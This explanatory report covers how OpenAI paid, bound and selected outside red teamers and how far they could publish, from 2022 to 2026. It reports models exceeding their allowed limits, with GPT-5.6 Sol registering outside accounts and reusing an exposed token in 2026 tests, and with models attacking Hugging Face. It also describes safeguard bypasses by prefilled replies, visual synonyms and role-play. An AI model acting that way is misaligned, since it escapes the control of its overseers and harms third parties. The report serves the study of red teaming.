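# Pay, non-disclosure and publication terms of the OpenAI Red Teaming Network

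## How OpenAI engaged outside testers before the network, 2022 to mid-2023

The OpenAI Red Teaming Network is a pool of outside experts whom OpenAI can call on to test its AI models for risks. In its September 2023 call for applicants, *Red Teaming Network*, OpenAI promised pay for project work, warned applicants about confidentiality, and contrasted the network with the "one-off engagements" that preceded it.

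Nobody appears to have published the contract that network members sign. Outsiders know its terms from OpenAI's descriptions, testers' accounts, and contracts that OpenAI wrote for other kinds of tester. No contract has surfaced for the projects of 2022 and early 2023, so the evidence for those is what OpenAI wrote afterwards and what testers told journalists or said on podcasts.

Red teaming means deliberately probing an AI system for harmful abilities, flaws and ways its safeguards fail. The name comes from security exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. OpenAI defined it as a structured search for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats" in its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI*, a submission to the US standards agency. The company distinguished internal red teaming, which its own staff do, from external red teaming, which brings in outside experts.

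*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, a white paper written for the company by Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), describes the testing procedure. A tester writes requests that the model should refuse or might get wrong, reads the responses, and files each exchange with a category, a risk rating and a note explaining the rating. OpenAI's staff then determine whether each finding violates an existing policy, and turn some findings into automated tests that they can rerun on later models.

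OpenAI has staff who can do this testing, but they lack the specialist and local knowledge of, for example, a chemist or a Kenyan lawyer. Ahmad and colleagues ranked such knowledge high among the reasons for using outside testers. They also argued that independent experts make the results more trustworthy by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". Testing before release gives OpenAI a chance to fix problems before they reach the public.

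Early access is also the main argument for secrecy. Ahmad and colleagues worried that a newly found way around a model's safeguards could help people who want to misuse it, and that testers with their own research or business interests could benefit from seeing the model early. The usual legal tool is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a person to reveal specified information. OpenAI publishes some of the findings in a system card, a document that accompanies a model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards.

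### DALL·E 2

According to Ahmad and colleagues, external red teaming at OpenAI began with DALL·E 2, a model that draws pictures from written descriptions. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) reports that in February 2022, before the release, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in the model.

OpenAI followed one of the researchers' main suggestions and limited the first release to trusted users. About 400 employees, board members, and hand-picked academics and artists got access, for non-commercial use only. Testers also found that they could get sexually explicit pictures past the filters with what Ahmad and colleagues call visual synonyms, which are requests for something innocent that looks like the forbidden thing. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before it deployed the system.

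Almost no information is available about the testers' terms. Vox did not report how OpenAI picked the 23, whether it paid them, or what it asked them to keep confidential. The word "invited" could describe either paid or unpaid work. In 2024, Ahmad and colleagues listed "fair compensation", informed consent and mental health resources among the things that protect testers from the strain of thinking like an attacker and handling disturbing material. They did not give an amount or say what the DALL·E 2 testers had received.

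### GPT-4

The outside testing of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, is better documented. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month, according to the system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It engaged more than 50 experts. OpenAI approached the experts itself and chose them for their research or experience in areas where earlier models had shown risks or where users were taking a growing interest. These areas included chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, disinformation, law and healthcare.

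OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of testers leaned towards people with advanced degrees or industry careers, typically with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks and probed the model's politics and values. The testers worked in several rounds, first on early versions with few safeguards and then on versions with safeguards still under development.

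OpenAI also arranged for an outside organisation, the Alignment Research Center, to do a preliminary check of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet. OpenAI has since classed this kind of evaluation, done by an outside body under a separate agreement, as third-party assessment rather than red teaming. The distinction matters for the terms because the two kinds of tester sign different agreements.

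OpenAI's passage on recruiting the GPT-4 experts doesn't mention pay or NDAs. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the testers for *OpenAI's red team*, which the Financial Times published a month after the model's release. She reported that the experts each spent 10 to 40 hours on testing over several months, and that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. That works out at $1,000 to $4,000 a person. If OpenAI paid all 50 experts at that rate, it would have spent $50,000 to $200,000 on their time.

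Murgia's evidence for the $100 figure is good but limited. She attributed it to multiple interviewees, not to OpenAI or a contract, and "most" refers to the people she spoke to, not to all 50. Her article names fourteen interviewees, so "most" could mean as few as eight. She did not report what the rest received. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* offers some independent support that testers were paid, but does not confirm the rate. It describes Andrew White, a chemical engineer there and one of Murgia's fourteen interviewees, as "paid by OpenAI" to try to make the model misbehave.

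After GPT-4's release, these testers spoke freely and under their own names. White told Murgia that he had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, then used it to propose a new nerve agent and find somewhere to have it made. Boru Gollo, a Nairobi lawyer and the only African tester, said that it gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Many of the testers thought that OpenAI had done a rigorous job before launch, but they were under no visible pressure to praise it. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher, argued that such testing had to go further in a Marketplace interview published the month GPT-4 was released, *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says*.

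Neither outlet reported whether OpenAI had cleared these conversations in advance, or what the testers had signed. The testers may have signed an NDA that lapsed on release or covered only certain details, or OpenAI may have given them permission to speak despite one. The interviews do show that testers on this project could describe their findings to the press after release, including critical ones. At least one of them was not free to do so before release.

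### Nathan Labenz's account

Unlike the academics on Murgia's list of interviewees, Nathan Labenz came to the testing as an OpenAI customer. He co-founded Waymark, a start-up whose software makes video adverts using OpenAI's models. He told the full story only in November 2023, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, when people were looking for an explanation. The two main versions are his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* and a longer spoken account on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

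The following account is Labenz's. No public reply is known from OpenAI or from the board member, whom he does not name, and any statements attributed to them come from Labenz.

In August 2022 OpenAI gave Waymark early access to the model that became GPT-4, as part of a preview for customers with a record of useful feedback. Labenz was astonished by the model and puzzled that the OpenAI employee who interviewed him as a customer seemed less impressed, so he asked whether there was a safety review he could join. OpenAI then invited him to the red team's Slack channel.

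He wrote that he "took $0". Nobody at OpenAI mentioned money, and he never asked. He heard that others were getting $100 an hour, possibly with a cap.

Labenz dropped his other work and, by his own estimate, tested the model for 80 hours a week over two months. By his account, there were about 30 participants, half of them were engaged, most had little skill at prompting a language model, and OpenAI gave them little direction. OpenAI's figure of "more than 50" may be higher because he saw only two months of a longer effort. OpenAI told the testers not to run benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. Labenz admits that he got around this by entering benchmark questions by hand, one at a time.

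Labenz was alarmed by how little control OpenAI seemed to have over the model. The first version would help with anything. When he played the part of an anti-AI radical, it eventually suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, and named some. Late in the project, he tested a "safety" version that OpenAI expected to refuse such requests. It refused a direct question about killing as many people as possible, but answered when Labenz typed the first few words of a willing reply on its behalf. He reported this, and OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce it.

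He began asking the staff whether OpenAI had set conditions that the model must meet before release, and whether there was a plan for the next, stronger one. They were friendly but told him that they could not discuss it. He warned them that this put him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone else. As he remembers it, they neither forbade nor approved this.

Labenz consulted a few friends in AI safety research. They advised him to approach OpenAI's board rather than go public, and put him in touch with one of its members. The member had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it, which Labenz could hardly believe. He urged the member to try it and to look into whether safety work was keeping up. The member thanked him and promised to investigate.

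Soon afterwards the team running the project called Labenz to a video meeting and ended his participation. In the written version, the reason they gave was that he had been "talking to people outside of OpenAI". Another tester, whom he had consulted, had reported him. Labenz thinks this person feared that any spread of the news would speed up the race to build such systems. The board member then wrote that the team had accused Labenz of "indiscretions" and that the board member would handle the matter internally from there.

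The essay and the podcast agree on the sequence of events and the reason for the removal, though not on the exact words. Both accounts come from Labenz, within days of each other, so neither independently confirms the other. He also warns that he has replayed the conversation with the board member so often that his memory of it may have shifted. His account is somewhat more credible because it is not an attack on OpenAI. He admits to bending the benchmark rule, says he supported releasing GPT-4, and spends a good part of both versions praising OpenAI's later safety work. He also reports that he wrote to the company afterwards, urging it to stop keeping testers so much in the dark, and that it replied that it had learned a lot from the first round and would do some things differently.

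The more serious gap is that Labenz does not describe signing an agreement in either account, so it is unclear whether he broke a contract or only an expectation. He had joined through a customer preview, which may have had its own terms. It is also unclear which conversation led to his removal. The reason he was given fits his conversations with friends better, since a board member is hardly an outsider, but the call came soon after he had gone to the board.

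Whatever Labenz had signed, the only penalty he describes is loss of access. He mentions no lawsuit, threat of one or demand for money, and OpenAI had no fee to withhold. His company, Waymark, stayed on OpenAI's website as a featured customer. Labenz still kept most of the story to himself for a year, partly to avoid advertising criminal uses of the model and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. That worry could keep someone whose company builds on OpenAI's models quiet about as effectively as an NDA.

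His case also shows how uneven the pay was. He worked eighty hours a week for two months, or roughly 700 hours, compared with the 10 to 40 that Murgia reported. At $100 an hour with no cap, OpenAI would have owed him about $70,000. It paid him nothing, while testers who worked a single full-time week earned up to $4,000. Labenz does not complain about this, and OpenAI may well have regarded him as a keen customer rather than a hired expert. But he tested the same pre-release model in the same channel, and OpenAI removed him from the project when he spoke to outsiders.

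## The terms announced in September 2023 and how members are chosen

OpenAI opened the network to applicants six months after it released GPT-4. The call for applicants is still OpenAI's fullest public statement of the terms. The page online in November 2026 has the same wording on pay, secrecy and selection as the December 2023 version.

The call consists of a main text and an FAQ. They differ in places, and some of the differences matter to anyone deciding whether to join.

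### Pay

OpenAI's announcement promised that all members would be "compensated for their contributions when they participate" in a red teaming project, and its FAQ promised pay for "time spent on red teaming projects". The FAQ wording suggests an hourly or daily rate rather than a flat fee or a prize for each flaw found. OpenAI did not give an amount, a cap or a method of calculation, or say whether pay varied by field of expertise.

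Both promises apply only to projects. OpenAI offered no pay for membership itself, so a member who is never invited to one would presumably earn nothing. It invited members to discuss red teaming with one another between projects but did not mention pay for that time.

Many members probably earn little from the network. OpenAI told applicants that they might contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours in a year. At $100 an hour, the usual rate for GPT-4 testers, they would earn $500 to $1,000, but OpenAI has not said whether it pays network members that rate.

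Some projects take much longer. For its 2024 article *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, Sherwood News interviewed four people who had tested OpenAI's models. One said they had tested five or six versions of GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, over three months. The outlet reported that OpenAI pays its testers, though some decline the money. It gave no amounts and did not identify the four as network members, so the article supports OpenAI's promise of pay only indirectly.

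### Secrecy

The main text and FAQ of OpenAI's announcement differ most on confidentiality. In the main text, OpenAI warned that involvement in "red teaming and other projects" is "often subject to" NDAs or remains confidential indefinitely. In the FAQ, it said without qualification that work for the network "is conducted under a non-disclosure agreement".

The main text may cover a wider range of activities, while the FAQ covers only the network. In that case, members should expect an NDA on every project. But "often" could also mean that OpenAI requires NDAs for pre-release models and is less strict about models already available to the public. Members may test both kinds, according to the FAQ.

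An applicant also cannot tell when the confidentiality obligation starts or ends. OpenAI did not specify whether members sign one NDA on joining or a new one for each project. Someone who signs on joining could be bound to secrecy without ever being paid. The terms present confidentiality for an "indefinite period" as an alternative to an NDA, so it is unclear whether the NDAs themselves expire, for example when OpenAI releases the model.

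The scope of the NDAs is also uncertain. An NDA could cover the flaws a tester finds, everything the tester learns about the model, or even the fact that the tester took part. Sherwood News reported that testers usually sign NDAs covering "certain specifics of the vulnerabilities they observe", but two of its four interviewees asked for anonymity because of the NDA they had signed. If the NDAs covered only technical details, these two could have given their names and shared general impressions. Either the agreements were broader than the article suggests, or the testers were unsure of the limits and were cautious.

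That is a change from April 2023, when Murgia could name fourteen GPT-4 testers. The caution of two people shows that at least some testers felt bound after a project ended, but it is not enough to show that OpenAI tightened its terms in between.

OpenAI encouraged members to discuss "general red teaming practices and findings" with each other outside projects. An NDA on findings would restrict these conversations unless it exempted fellow members, and OpenAI mentioned no such exemption. Members have some reason to want this clarified, since a fellow tester reported Labenz.

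### Publishing

OpenAI assured applicants that membership "won't restrict you from publishing your research or pursuing other opportunities", but warned them about NDAs in the same sentence. The assurance therefore seems to protect members' independent work, but not what they learn on a project.

This boundary is hard to draw for the specialists OpenAI wants to recruit. Suppose a member who studies ways around AI safeguards for a living discovers a new one during a project. Months later, the member tries it on the publicly released model and it still works. OpenAI gave no guidance on whether the member could publish that as independent research. The call for applicants also did not say whether members would need the company's prior written approval to publish. The contract clauses that have since become public come from agreements with other kinds of tester.

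OpenAI told applicants that it had "historically published many" of the project findings in system cards and blog posts. This wording leaves OpenAI free to choose which findings to publish. In its February 2024 submission to NIST, OpenAI said that system cards contain the "key findings" and that publishing them helps other developers learn from the testing. Ahmad and colleagues listed details that a company "might choose to disclose", including the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced its decisions.

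There can be good reasons to withhold a finding. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) leaves out the details of some attacks to avoid helping future attackers. But Sherwood News noted that OpenAI's two most recent model releases at the time came with less detail about bad behaviour than GPT-4 had. Members have no published procedure for objecting if they think OpenAI has left out or played down an important finding.

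### Admission to the network

Selection has two stages: OpenAI first admits experts to the pool, then picks from the pool for each project. For admission, OpenAI published "some criteria", which suggests that there were others. It was looking for:

- expertise or experience in a relevant field
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including groups that are usually underrepresented
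- a wide geographic spread
- fluency in more than one language
- technical ability, though this was not a requirement

Applicants did not need experience with AI. The call lists 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, law, child safety, anthropology and steganography (hiding messages). The emphasis on geography and languages addresses the Western slant that OpenAI had admitted in its choice of GPT-4 testers. OpenAI did not explain how it would weigh the criteria, and it does not appear to have published how many people applied or were accepted.

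OpenAI repeated all seven criteria, with only small changes of wording, when it described the network to NIST the following February. For example, it now called technical ability "helpful but not required". Neither the call nor the NIST submission defines the least specific criterion, "no conflicts of interest".

A strict reading would exclude many experts. It could rule out an academic funded by a rival AI company, or an OpenAI customer like Labenz. Even the fee from OpenAI would create a conflict for someone whose job is to criticise its models. OpenAI cannot have intended such a broad rule. A year after the call, Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged that testers often have "research interests or other stakes" outside their testing role. Either OpenAI interprets the criterion loosely, or it relies on applicants to decide what counts.

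OpenAI has since been more explicit with other outsiders. In November 2026 it announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would carry out independent assessments on its premises. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has separate sections on conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, dispute resolution, and publication. These rules are for the embedded assessors, and nothing suggests that they also cover network members. They do show that OpenAI thinks such matters warrant public rules when the assessor is an organisation with deep access.

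### Selection for a project

OpenAI chooses members for projects based on "the right fit" and contacts them directly, so members do not apply. It told applicants that it would "emphasize new perspectives" in later rounds and that they should not expect an invitation for every new model. It has published no rule for rotating invitations and no way for members to challenge its choices.

What counts as fit depends on decisions OpenAI's staff make before they bring in outsiders. According to a 2024 white paper by Ahmad and colleagues, the process begins with threat modelling, in which staff work out who might use the model to cause harm, how, and to whom. They consider early test results, where earlier models broke the company's content rules, and how people will probably use the new one. Political events can also matter, and OpenAI gave the many elections of 2024 as an example in its submission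 to NIST.

Staff then rank the areas to test and ideally attach questions to each. In the natural sciences, for instance, they might ask whether the model makes dangerous work much faster or cheaper, or reduces the expertise it requires. After that, they choose a team to suit the list, considering profession, education, gender, age, location and languages. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL·E 3, a later image generator, OpenAI was more interested in people who understood misleading pictures and social bias.

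The reason Ahmad and colleagues gave for this order is that staff see the early results first and know how the model was built. Outside testers can broaden or refine the list once they start. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), a short summary of the white paper, says the internal priorities "guide the formation of red teams".

If staff overlook a risk, they may not invite the expert who would have noticed it. Open-ended testing reduces this problem because a lawyer, for example, can find a privacy flaw by chance, but a member who was not invited cannot contribute.

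This kind of selection also lets OpenAI drop people quietly. It had to remove Labenz from the GPT-4 project in a video meeting. With a pool, it could stop inviting a tester it found troublesome, and the tester could not tell this from an ordinary lack of fit. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done so.

### The GPT-4o and ChatGPT agent projects

Testing of GPT-4o began in early March 2024, about three months after applications to the network closed. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers took part, who between them spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries.

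OpenAI ran the project in four phases, which lasted until late June. Ten people tested early versions of the model, 30 tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 tested more advanced candidates. In the last phase, 65 people tried near-final versions through the iPhone app, as an ordinary user would. The phases had 170 places in total, but OpenAI counted only "more than 100" testers, so some people probably worked on more than one phase.

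OpenAI's description of this testing does not mention the network, but there are strong hints that many of the testers belonged to it. A footnote lists the fields in which the testers reported expertise, and they are the same 26 fields, in the same order, as in the call for applicants. That match would be unlikely if OpenAI had recruited the testers some other way. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure about its safety practices, also describes the network and, in the next paragraph, uses the GPT-4o testers as its example of red teaming in practice.

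Still, the network was probably not the only source of testers. Sherwood News found that Haize Labs, a company that sells red teaming, had also been paid to test GPT-4o. The figure of 100 is therefore not a reliable guide to the network's size.

OpenAI stated in July 2025 that 16 testers from the network had checked the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. Each tester had a PhD relevant to biosafety and had taken part in earlier biosafety projects for the company.

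The 16 testers filed 179 reports, 110 on conversations they considered unsafe and 69 on conversations they thought safe but worth a second look. OpenAI found that 16 of the 179 exceeded its internal risk thresholds. It then either fixed the problem or decided, after a manual review, that its rules allowed the content. A subject matter expert guided the scoring, but OpenAI made the final decision on what counted as a failure.

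Here OpenAI chose proven specialists over newcomers. This does not necessarily contradict its promise to emphasise new perspectives, because few people have the background to judge whether a biological answer is dangerous. In a second study, which measured whether the product would help a beginner, experienced network members without a biosafety background tried out the method first. A vendor then supplied contractors trained in other sciences to act as the beginners. These contractors tested an unreleased OpenAI product without coming through the network, and their terms may have been quite different.

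Trying to defeat safeguards would normally break OpenAI's rules, but an undated copy of its usage policy makes an exception for people whose efforts OpenAI supports, such as network experts. During testing of ChatGPT agent, however, OpenAI rehearsed its enforcement by sending two days of testers' activity through its normal review system, and staff banned the accounts involved. OpenAI did not say whether it had warned the testers or how soon they got their access back.

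### Public names and new applications

OpenAI does not appear to have published a list of network members, but Sherwood News reported that it lists the individuals and organisations that take part in particular projects. If the outlet's two anonymous interviewees were already on such a list, their anonymity hid only what they had told a journalist, since their work for OpenAI was public. Whether OpenAI names testers may vary by project. Its account of the ChatGPT agent testing gave the qualifications of the 16 biosafety testers but not their names.

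Applications closed on 1 December 2023. Soon afterwards OpenAI wrote that it might reopen them "in the near future", but there is no sign that it has. On 19 November 2026, OpenAI's page for the network still listed applications as closed, with the 2023 closing date. OpenAI could have added members by private invitation since then, but it has not announced doing so.

In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) also invited applications for a safety fellowship, a pilot programme in which outside researchers pursue their own safety projects for about five months. The same month it launched a contest to find a single prompt that would defeat the biological safeguards of its GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offers $25,000 to the first person who fully succeeds, with smaller awards at the company's discretion. Contestants are therefore paid for results, while network members are to be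 paid for their time, according to the network's FAQ.

Anyone could apply to the contest, but OpenAI also sent invitations to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". The network's biosafety specialists would be natural candidates for that list, though OpenAI has not disclosed who is on it. OpenAI also said that "expert humans and external testers" looked for gaps in the safeguards of GPT-5.6, released later in 2026. That description could cover network members, outside companies or both.

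## Disputes over terms and the contract language published, 2024 to 2026

On 26 November 2024 a group of artists gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, to protest against their testing terms. In the accompanying open letter, *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, Elwes, Akten and colleagues wrote that they had joined on the promise of being "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". They felt OpenAI was instead using them for free labour and publicity.

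The artists said OpenAI had offered about 300 artists free use of the tool. Hundreds were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay, for a company valued at $150 billion. A competition would reward a few of them with a screening of their films, which the artists considered too little for the marketing value OpenAI received. They also objected that OpenAI's team had to approve every output before they could share it.

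Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that the artists posted their letter on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, along with a way for anyone to use Sora. They shared access to the running tool, not a copy of the model, so OpenAI could end the leak by switching Sora off. After about three hours, it did so for all the artists, including those who had not protested.

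TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* says the protesters accused OpenAI of forcing testers to share only positive feedback. Their letter objects more narrowly to the approval of outputs, presumably the videos, and does not address whether the artists could criticise Sora in words.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that the artists had "no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool". A spokesperson told Artnet that the company would continue to support artists with free access, grants and events. The reply roughly answers the complaint about pay, by denying that the artists owed OpenAI any work, but it does not address the approval rule. Artnet presumably meant that the artists' only obligation was to keep confidential details secret, though its article says they had to share them with the public. Artnet asked the protesters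 whether OpenAI had any legal standing to stop them sharing outputs, and they declined to answer.

This was an artist programme, and neither the letter nor OpenAI's reply connects it with the network. OpenAI's 2023 promise to pay applied to network members, so OpenAI does not appear to have broken it. But if the artists described their invitation accurately, OpenAI has used the term "red teamers" for people it did not pay. An expert invited as a "red teamer" therefore cannot assume that the network's terms apply.

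### OpenAI's survey answers of July 2025

OpenAI gave a fuller account of its publication rules in July 2025, in reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of AI. The survey asked companies about independent testing of a model before release, and OpenAI answered about o3, one of its reasoning models. A question on publication listed several arrangements and asked companies to mark all that had applied. OpenAI marked four and added notes:

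- Evaluators may publish without approval if they run their tests independently on the released model.
- Results from "the red teaming period" are under an NDA or need OpenAI's prior approval. An evaluator who wants to publish details from that period must go through company review and possible redaction.
- OpenAI and the evaluator agree on excerpts for the system card, but OpenAI has "the final say" on its content.
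- In some cases OpenAI writes its own summary of the findings, which it shows to the evaluator before release.

OpenAI did not select the option of committing in advance to publish an independent report unredacted, though Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, did. But Zhipu described its outside testing as something it intended to do and would not name the testers, so outsiders cannot check how the commitment worked.

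OpenAI's phrase "red teaming period" is hard to use as evidence because it came in answer to a question about organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, whose work OpenAI elsewhere separates from red teaming. OpenAI probably meant the weeks before release, when outsiders of all kinds test the model. If so, the same rule may well apply to network members, but the answer does not establish that.

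OpenAI also said that it had paid private consultants "in some instances" and that payment did not depend on what they found, but it gave no amounts. Evaluators could ask OpenAI not to keep records of their prompts and the model's replies, though OpenAI could not always arrange this for unreleased models.

### The contract excerpts of November 2025

Four months later, OpenAI published some contract language in an appendix to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The appendix contains three passages from agreements with third-party assessors, whom OpenAI distinguishes from red teamers. OpenAI called the passages "illustrative", so other agreements may differ. It is unknown how closely the network's contracts match them.

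The passages seem to come from at least two kinds of agreement. Two passages call the tester a "Supplier" who performs services for OpenAI, while the third refers to a "Researcher" and is much more lenient.

Under the publication clause, a supplier may use its own results non-commercially for research, academic publication, science and education. The supplier either "retains" this right or gets it back from OpenAI under a licence, which suggests that OpenAI owns the results under some agreements. The supplier must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without advance written permission, and must submit the work to OpenAI and obtain written approval before publishing or disclosing it. Journalism is not among the listed purposes, so the clause probably would not cover press interviews like those GPT-4 testers gave in 2023.

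Confidential information includes any version of a model that the public cannot use on the proposed publication date, along with that version's outputs and anything the supplier created or discovered with it. A version that was secret during testing therefore counts as non-public until OpenAI releases it, and permanently if OpenAI never does.

The published wording sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no limit on its reasons for refusing. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI said it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and cited reports it had cleared, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. These examples show that assessors do get approval, but not how often OpenAI refused it or what it asked assessors to remove.

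The supplier's secrecy clause is broader. It covers anything the supplier learns about OpenAI's business, products or research through the work, all of the supplier's work product, and the terms of the agreement. The supplier may use this information only to perform services for OpenAI. The clause exempts information that becomes public through no fault of the supplier, that the supplier can show it already had, or that it rightfully receives from someone else. The excerpt contains no end date, which would fit the warning about indefinite confidentiality in the 2023 call.

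"All work product" includes results from publicly available models. If the two supplier clauses belong to the same contract, a supplier hired to test such a model would need permission to publish the results. This is consistent with the survey answer, in which OpenAI exempted only tests that evaluators run independently.

The secrecy of the terms might also explain why nobody has published the network's contract. If members sign the same clause, posting the contract would breach it.

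The researcher clause requires the researcher to keep information secret for two years after its disclosure, and to protect trade secrets for as long as they remain trade secrets. In non-commercial research and academic work, the researcher may publish anything that OpenAI approves in writing. Results from a version that OpenAI has made generally available need no approval, but the clause expressly excludes results from other versions from this exemption.

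The researcher may also disclose information that is public, that they already had or rightfully received from a third party, or that colleagues without access to OpenAI's secrets developed independently, provided they can document this. When a law or court order requires disclosure, the researcher may comply, but must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. A researcher who volunteered a concern to a regulator would not obviously qualify for that exception, though whistleblower law might protect them regardless of the contract.

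OpenAI said that it offers compensation to all third-party assessors and that some decline it. It may pay them directly, subsidise their use of its models, or both. It added, "No payment is ever contingent on the results". The network's 2023 terms are consistent with this, since they promise pay for time spent. OpenAI published no rates for third-party assessors or network members.

### A flaw found before launch

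Suppose that a month before launch, a tester finds that a certain kind of role-play gets a pre-release version of the model to give dangerous instructions. The tester wants to describe this flaw in a non-commercial research paper. What the tester may publish depends on the clause and on whether OpenAI releases that exact version or a later one.

| Clause | Was that version released? | Day before launch | Day after launch | Three years later |
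|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier: publication | Yes | Needs written permission and approval | Needs written approval | Needs written approval |
| Supplier: publication | Never | Needs written permission and approval | Needs written permission and approval | Needs written permission and approval |
| Supplier: secrecy | Either | Confidential | Confidential, unless the flaw has become public | Confidential, unless the flaw has become public |
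| Researcher | Yes | Needs written approval | May publish | May publish |
| Researcher | Never | Needs written approval | Needs written approval | May publish, unless it is a trade secret |

A model's launch does little to free a supplier to discuss a flaw it found, because the launch makes the model public but not the flaw. If OpenAI described the flaw in the system card, that information would be public and the supplier could repeat it, but a paper based on the supplier's own results would still need approval under the publication clause.

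The researcher can publish the day after launch if the tested version is the one that launched. OpenAI might object that it changed the safeguards around the model after the test, so the result did not come from the public version. Repeating the test on the released product would largely remove that objection.

A supplier who repeats the test takes a greater risk. According to the survey answer, independent tests of a released model may be published. But the secrecy clause bars the supplier from using confidential information for anything except OpenAI's work, and knowing which role-play to try is part of the supplier's confidential work product. Network members would face the same risk if their contract has a similar clause.

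After three years the supplier is no better off. The researcher's two-year limit has passed, but two complications remain. First, the period runs from the "disclosure" of the information, and OpenAI did not disclose the flaw to the researcher, who found it. The researcher could argue that disclosure happened when the model produced the output. Second, OpenAI could claim that the flaw is a trade secret, broadly meaning information that is valuable because its owner keeps it secret. This would be hard to argue for a flaw that OpenAI fixed years ago, unless the flaw revealed something about how the company trains or filters its models.

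In the GPT-4o project, only the last of four phases used near-final versions, so testers probably found many flaws in versions that were never released. If OpenAI fixes a flaw before launch, nobody can reproduce it on the public model, and the supplier clauses let OpenAI decide whether the tester may disclose it.

### The bounties of 2026

OpenAI's biological contests have stricter secrecy terms than the researcher clause. In the $25,000 GPT-5.5 contest, which set five biosafety questions, an NDA covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. The announced terms include no end date or exception for research, and they apply equally to contestants who win nothing.

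OpenAI (2025) had already offered the same top prize under the same NDA wording in July 2025, for a contest with ten questions. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 contest into an ongoing private programme and raised the top reward to $50,000. Participants still have to sign an NDA.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that rewards findings such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information (OpenAI, 2026). The program excludes jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, although OpenAI's private contests cover certain kinds. Much of what a network member might find would therefore not qualify for the bounty.

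SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion. Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, reported two payouts in the first few days, averaging $500. A GPT-4 tester paid $100 an hour earned that much in five hours, regardless of what they found.

The safety bounty's disclosure rules are less clear. According to SecurityWeek, it follows the rules of OpenAI's older security bounty, with several additions. *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023) reported that when the security bounty opened in 2023, participants had to keep the details of a flaw confidential until OpenAI's security team authorised their release. This amounts to prior approval for releasing the details of a flaw, but not for a whole publication.

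In November 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a less restrictive security policy. Under this policy, the company asks people not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix, and commits to coordinating a disclosure date with them afterwards. But the policy covers technical security flaws and expressly excludes jailbreaks and other problems with model behaviour, so it is unclear whether someone who reports a safety problem through the newer bounty can count on a disclosure date.

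### Changes after the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models reached real systems on the internet during cybersecurity tests run by two outside organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it to register accounts with outside services and reuse an access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. Irregular, a security testing company, had meant to keep its tests offline but misconfigured them, and a model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target.

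OpenAI (2026) responded on 4 August by promising to review its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover the scope of tests, internet access, isolation, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident reporting. OpenAI did not mention pay, NDAs or publication.

Publication terms did change that autumn, at least for a few organisations. In a separate incident, OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face. After details emerged and the rival company Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. AI companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what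 safety assessors should test*.

The November agreements with the four embedded assessors put some of this into practice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI receives it in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the redactions significantly affect the conclusions, Transluce may say so publicly. It will also give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

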